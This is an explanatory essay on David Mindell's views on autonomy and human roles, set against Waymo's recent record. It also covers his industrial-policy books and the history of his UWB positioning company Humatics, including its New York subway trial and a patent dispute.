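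In 2015 Mindell asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. That was a reasonable question then, but Waymo can now answer it with data from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may not reflect how the current ones perform.

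Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On November 11, California regulators barred its driverless cars from freeways after three cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as it had in May after similar incidents. These incidents fit well with Mindell's 2015 warning that people on the spot see things engineers find difficult to foresee.

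Waymo also still needs people. A report on seven companies by Senator Markey's office (2026) describes how a remote worker can give a car an approval or a clarification in a confusing situation, while the car's software does the driving. In Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo said its staff had never driven the cars remotely on the road. Some could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the remote team helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles.

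According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to less than two minutes of their time per ride. (The figure leaves out everyone who cleans, repairs or programs the cars.)

Mindell was right that people would stay in the system, but he greatly overestimated how much of the driving they would do. He prefers to ask where the people are, who they are and what they are doing, and these are still good questions. A Waymo official told senators in February that some of the company's remote workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). But a car that sends a request for advice every 200 miles is much closer to 10 on Sheridan's scale than to 5.

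His 2019 timetable also looks too pessimistic. During the crisis over the Boeing 737 MAX's control systems, he told MIT News that he sometimes thought it could take "the better part of this century" to learn to build robust autonomy into safety-critical systems at scale. Waymo reached its present size on city streets only seven years later. The freeway bans show that robust autonomy is still hard to achieve, but they are a poor reason to expect the rest to take until late in the century.

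These results do not settle much about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The main cases in *Our Robots, Ourselves* are vehicles, and Mindell's argument for keeping people involved depends heavily on physical danger and unpredictable surroundings. An agent that writes code or handles invoices can also do damage, but people can often test or undo its work in ways that are impossible with a car crash. His history therefore gives little reason to expect such agents to need constant supervision. His criticism of the replacement myth applies to them more easily, since software can also change a job without doing it the way a person did.

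Mindell now puts that point modestly. In unSILOed Podcast's *The Modern Challenges of Aerospace, Automation, and Enlightenment*, an interview about his 2025 book, he agreed that technology lets fewer people do the same work, which he called the definition of productivity. But he said machines rarely take over a job and do it the same way. On Deployed, a podcast about putting robots to commercial use, he and a former student discussed why industry takes about 30 years to transform and why it has too few robots. They also talked about AI companies, from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, as stories about people. He sees AI as one more technology that people will have to fit into their institutions, and he expects industry to do this slowly.

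### Work and industry

MIT created its Task Force on the Work of the Future in 2018 to study how new technology was affecting jobs. Mindell led it with the economist David Autor, who had praised *Our Robots, Ourselves* when it came out, and Elisabeth Reynolds was its executive director. The three turned its findings into *The Work of the Future* (2022). They did not expect robots to cause mass unemployment, because the economy keeps creating new kinds of work. They worried more about the quality of jobs, since the pay of most American workers had lagged far behind productivity. They called for more training, stronger labor protections and public investment in innovation. They based their case against the replacement myth on wages and employment across the whole economy, which is broader evidence than a few famous machines.

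*The New Lunar Society*, published in February 2025, is about how to rebuild American industry. Its 44 short chapters alternate between current industry and the original Lunar Society, a circle of friends around Birmingham, England, in the eighteenth century who met monthly at the full moon so they could travel home safely. Members included the potter Josiah Wedgwood, the engineer James Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton. In Mindell's account, Watt's steam engine was a new product and Boulton contributed a new process for making things. The society connected the two, and Mindell thinks American industry has too often lost that connection.

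He told the unSILOed Podcast that very few people at MIT know much about the processes that make and maintain industrial systems. This knowledge can lead to new products. For example, a phone company that knows exactly how its current phone is made can see where the design was too cautious and use the spare capacity in the next one. He also wants manufacturers to learn from aircraft, which can last 50 to 70 years because their designers plan for maintenance and upgrades. Since large industrial systems change slowly, he argues that any technology meant to transform one by 2050, such as a low-carbon power grid, must be ready now.

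Eric Wenaas (2026), in a review for *Technology and Society*, found the history excellent and recommended the book, but its plan did not persuade him. The last chapter describes what a new industrialism should look like without ranking its requirements, estimating their costs or identifying the policies that would bring them about. Wenaas called this "utopian at best." He pointed to *Remaking America*, a 2013 collection that contained most of the same ideas along with proposals on taxes, trade and training.

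At the book's launch, Mindell said it was not about policy and called it "a steampunk fairy tale that actually happened." That is a good defense of the historical chapters but a weaker one of the final chapter, because he also argues that the technology for 2050 must be ready today, and with so little time someone has to decide what to fund first. For his part, he has held dinners for company founders, investors, policymakers and frontline workers, a group he also calls the Lunar Society.

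## Humatics and the business of precise positioning

In 2011 Mindell began a sabbatical year as scholar-in-residence at Aurora Flight Sciences, a company that develops unmanned aircraft. *Professor David Mindell Joins Aurora as Scholar-in-Residence*, in sUAS News, reported that he would study how to design and operate such aircraft, including the interfaces people use to direct them at different levels of autonomy. He was also working in a new MIT laboratory that studied similar questions in surgery, spaceflight and military robotics.

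Mindell's patents are better evidence of what he contributed than that announcement, which covered only plans. According to Humatics, the 34 patents that name him cover autonomous helicopters, radio navigation and AI-assisted piloting, in which software takes over some of the crew's work while a person stays in command. US law requires a named inventor to have helped conceive at least part of the invention, so Mindell contributed to the technology of these aircraft as well as studying them as a historian. The company does not specify how many of the patents concern aircraft or which came from his time at Aurora.

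### Founding the company

In 2014 Mindell teamed up with Gary Cohen, who had advised biotech companies near MIT on intellectual property. Early the next year he and Greg Charvat, a radar expert who had worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built a prototype navigation system. They started the company two weeks later, according to MIT News' *An interdisciplinary approach to accelerating human-machine collaboration*. Charvat became its chief technology officer and first employee. The name Humatics combines "human" and "robotics."

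GPS works poorly or not at all indoors and underground, so warehouses, factories and subways often lacked good data on where their machines were. Mindell thought methods used in the deep sea and in aviation would help. He used the term microlocation for finding the position of people and machines to within centimeters or millimeters. Ballard and Dave Scott, who had commanded Apollo 15, became founding scientific advisers. James Kinsey, who had worked on undersea navigation at Woods Hole, joined in 2016.

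Mindell told MIT News in 2019 that in five years people would look back and say, "I can't believe we didn't know where anything was." That was too optimistic, at least for the New York subway, the site of Humatics' best-known trial. In 2025, the subway's operator still had only a rough idea of where its trains were in most of the system.

### From a radio pulse to a position

Humatics' rail system uses ultra-wideband (UWB), a kind of radio that sends very short pulses over a wide band of frequencies. It calculates distances from signals' travel times, as Jason's navigators did, but uses radio instead of sound and fixed beacons instead of transponders. Each beacon replies after a known delay, which the vehicle's radio subtracts from the round-trip time. If a beacon is 60 meters away, the pulse takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) each way.

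Radio travels about 300 million meters a second, so the time it takes to cover 2 centimeters is:

0.02 / 300,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000067 seconds

That is 67 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. Even a very good clock can be too inaccurate at this scale. If the beacon waits 200 microseconds before it replies and its clock is wrong by one part in a million, the reply is 200 picoseconds early or late. This makes the distance wrong by 3 centimeters unless the radios correct for it.

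As in spread-spectrum sonar, the wide band helps the receiver reject echoes. *Building a local positioning system to track runners using Ultra-Wideband* (Paret, 2026) describes a system that uses 500 megahertz of spectrum. A signal that wide can form a pulse lasting about 2 nanoseconds, or about 60 centimeters long. If an echo's path is at least that much longer than the direct one, the echo arrives after the direct pulse has passed. A 20-megahertz Wi-Fi signal can only form a pulse about 15 meters long, so indoors most echoes overlap the direct signal. Even with ultra-wideband, the receiver must find the start of the pulse to within about a thirtieth of its length to be accurate to 2 centimeters.

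Distances to four well-placed beacons give a single position in three dimensions. A train needs fewer because it can only be on its track. Humatics also fits the train with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The radio distances correct the unit's drift, as the transponders corrected the drift of Jason's Doppler sonar. In a 2020 paper on rail navigation, Humatics reported that this combination could still locate a train when the radios were briefly unavailable.

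MIT News described the weaknesses of the alternatives that factories and warehouses use. RFID tags, which identify objects by radio, have a short range and are expensive to deploy over large areas. Cameras and laser scanners can work poorly in rain and changing light. Floor tape containing wires or magnets keeps robots on fixed routes, which is a problem if the layout often changes.

UWB avoids these problems, but someone has to install the beacons and measure exactly where they are. A robot with cameras or a laser scanner can enter a building without that preparation. UWB also locates only things that carry a radio, so a robot still needs another sensor to detect a stray pallet or a visitor without a tag. Mindell accepts the reliance on beacons because he thinks engineers are wrong to want robots that need no infrastructure.

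### Millimeters and centimeters

In 2019 MIT News described Humatics as having "millimeter-scale location tracking," but reported that its beacons were accurate to 2 centimeters and had a range of up to 500 meters. The two figures referred to different hardware. In February 2018 Humatics had announced it was buying 5D Robotics and its subsidiary Time Domain, which made UWB radios (Humatics, 2018). It described its own sensors, still in development, as precise to millimeters at up to 30 meters, while the radios it was acquiring were precise to centimeters at up to 500 meters.

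5D Robotics (2016) had already advertised Time Domain's radios as accurate to 2 centimeters, so Humatics bought that level of accuracy rather than developing it. Humatics, founded in 2015, later wrote that it "invented UWB in 1987," apparently counting Time Domain's history as its own.

The advertised accuracy is lower still on a moving train. Humatics (2020) promised to locate trains to within 10 centimeters at high speed and in all weather. That is more than enough to keep trains apart, and it is more useful to a transit agency than the company's general marketing, which offered "centimeters, millimeters, or microns."

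### The New York subway trial

Most of New York's subway signals detect a train when its wheels complete an electrical circuit between the rails. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, explains in *CBTC* (2025) that this method shows only that some part of a train is somewhere in a section of track, which can be over 1,000 feet long. Trains must therefore keep far apart. Under communications-based train control (CBTC), trains continuously report their positions by radio. The stretch of track that must stay clear moves along with each train, so trains can run closer together.

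CBTC trains usually work out their positions from sensors that count wheel turns, Doppler radars and transponders on the track. Humatics (2020) offered its system as a direct replacement for all three. In March 2019 the MTA awarded two contracts to test UWB for this purpose on lines that already had CBTC, one to Siemens and Humatics on the L line and the other to Thales and Piper Networks on the 7 line. The budget for both was $56 million, according to the MTA's *Capital Program Oversight Committee Meeting* (2020). The teams collected much of their data in "shadow mode," in which a new system runs alongside the existing one without controlling the trains.

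The MTA reported nine months of ultra-wideband testing, with four trains on each of the Flushing and Canarsie lines and 2,500 hours of operational data, according to Mass Transit's *MTA demonstrates successful ultra-wideband technology pilot on Flushing and Canarsie lines* (2020). Humatics' *Modernizing the MTA's signaling system with Ultra Wideband Technology* gives the figures as 10 months, four trains and 5.5 miles of track in Brooklyn.

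The most striking figure comes only from Humatics, which says its system could be fitted to a train in 4 days, compared with over 30 for traditional CBTC equipment. The MTA agreed that installation could be faster, because UWB needs nothing under the cars, but gave no number of days. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Humatics' system replaces only the positioning sensors, and a train would still need the computer and radio that handle the rest of CBTC.

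Some of the other company figures also need care:

- **Beacons:** Humatics needed one every 360 feet on average, and said that ordinary commercial UWB needed one nearly every 100 feet. Over 5.5 miles, that is about 80 beacons instead of 290.
- **Availability:** The company reported that its system was available at least 99.9999 percent of the time. That would allow only 9 seconds of failure in 2,500 hours.
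- **Operating time:** By 2021 the company was claiming more than a million hours of operation. A million hours is 114 years, so it must have added together the hours of many devices. Eighty beacons would reach that total in about 17 months.
- **Safety:** Independent assessors judged the system "safety certifiable," according to the company. This means they thought it could pass certification, not that it had.

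Pete Tomlin, the subway's head of signaling, called UWB "a game-changer" in January 2020, but left the agency soon afterward. Vantuono warned in *Positioning, The Next Generation* that projects like this needed a strong champion inside the agency. In 2021, RFID Journal's *UWB Rail-Guidance System to Go Global with UWB Alliance Consulting Service* reported that the MTA intended to adopt Humatics' system permanently.

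The next contract was more limited. Mass Transit's *Humatics awarded MTA contract to develop interoperable Ultra Wideband train positioning* (2021) reported in July that Humatics and Siemens had 14.5 months to develop a UWB specification that would let different suppliers' equipment work together. Vantuono's *Humatics, Siemens Partner on NYCT UWB* put the contract's value at $14 million. The contract was meant to lay "the foundation" for using UWB in passenger service and did not pay for equipping a whole line.

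The system has probably not entered regular service in New York. The MTA's 2025 account of CBTC lists the lines that are getting it and does not mention UWB. Worrell's *NYMTA Awards Crosstown Partners CBTC Contract* reports that the contract for one of those lines, the Crosstown Line, went to Thales and a construction partner. YesPress' *James Kinsey*, a promotional profile from 2026, still presents the subway work as a completed pilot, though Humatics would have good reason to advertise any further use.

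The company has also tested its system elsewhere. Humatics announced that Hitachi Rail had found the system met all the positioning requirements for CBTC, and that the two companies would bring a joint product to market. According to its profile in Global Railway Review, Humatics had equipment on 15 kilometers of track in three countries. The 5.5 miles in Brooklyn would account for more than half of that.

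### The patent dispute

The third bidder for the subway trial was Metrom Rail, an Illinois company that had used UWB to prevent collisions between track-maintenance vehicles. It was also a winner of the MTA's 2017 contest for ideas to improve the subway. In 2023 it sued Humatics, Siemens, Thales and Piper for patent infringement.

Metrom Rail's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the MTA based the trial on Metrom's design and that the winners copied its technology. It also alleges that Time Domain had supplied Metrom's radios for at least five years before Humatics bought the company, and so knew what Metrom needed for railroads. Humatics has advertised that two of the contest's four winning signaling entries, presumably including Metrom's, used its radios.

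A judge paused the suit in January 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Siemens Wins a Pause of Patent Case Tied to NYC Subway Contract* (2024) reported. Humatics and others had asked the US patent office to cancel some of Metrom's patent claims as obvious. The office's appeal board rejected some claims and upheld others. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), an appeals court agreed with the rejections in May 2026 and overturned the board's decision to uphold other claims. The ruling weakens Metrom's position, but it did not address whether anyone had copied Metrom's work.

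### From chief executive to investor

Mindell ran Humatics for its first six years. When it bought 5D Robotics in 2018, he expected the technology to spread from factories to cities. He told Xconomy that a factory offered a glimpse of what a city would look like in 10 years (*In 5D Deal, “Microlocation” Startup Humatics Eyes Smart Cities, Cars*). The companies did not disclose the price (Crowe, 2018, *Humatics acquires 5D Robotics to expand microlocation technology*). The best available figure for the company's later Series B, usually a startup's second large round of investment, is $30 million, from YesPress.

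Humatics (2021) announced on March 2 that Shawn Henry would become chief executive and Mindell would become executive chairman. Mindell said the company was moving from developing technology to "revenue growth and scaled deployment," which suited Henry's experience. Kinsey, a founding officer who had helped win and run the New York projects, has since become chief executive. Like Mindell, he learned navigation on undersea robots.

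In 2026 Humatics is still a private company, with Mindell as executive chairman. Its two main products are Milo for workplaces and Mobility for transit, and it also advertises work on an Airbus final assembly line. This is narrower than its scope in 2018, which included smart cities and self-driving cars. The technology has done well in trials, but there is little public evidence that customers have adopted it widely.

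The board includes Trevor Zimmerman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackhorn Ventures, and Amy Villeneuve, who was president of the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems before Amazon bought it. Mindell has also become an investor through Unless, which Humatics describes as an investment firm "catalyzing the next industrial revolution." That aim is close to the program of *The New Lunar Society*.

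Mindell therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of automation he advocates. He published *Our Robots, Ourselves*, with its case against full autonomy, about nine months after starting a company to help people and robots work together. He had formed his views over decades of work with undersea robots, not to sell beacons. Humatics' technology would also be just as useful to an unsupervised machine, and in 2018 the company named autonomous vehicles as one of its markets. His financial interest bears more directly on his arguments that robots should rely on infrastructure and that American industry needs more investment. On *Deployed*, which the robotics company Cobot produces, he said that industry lacks robots, and he would also profit if it bought more of them.
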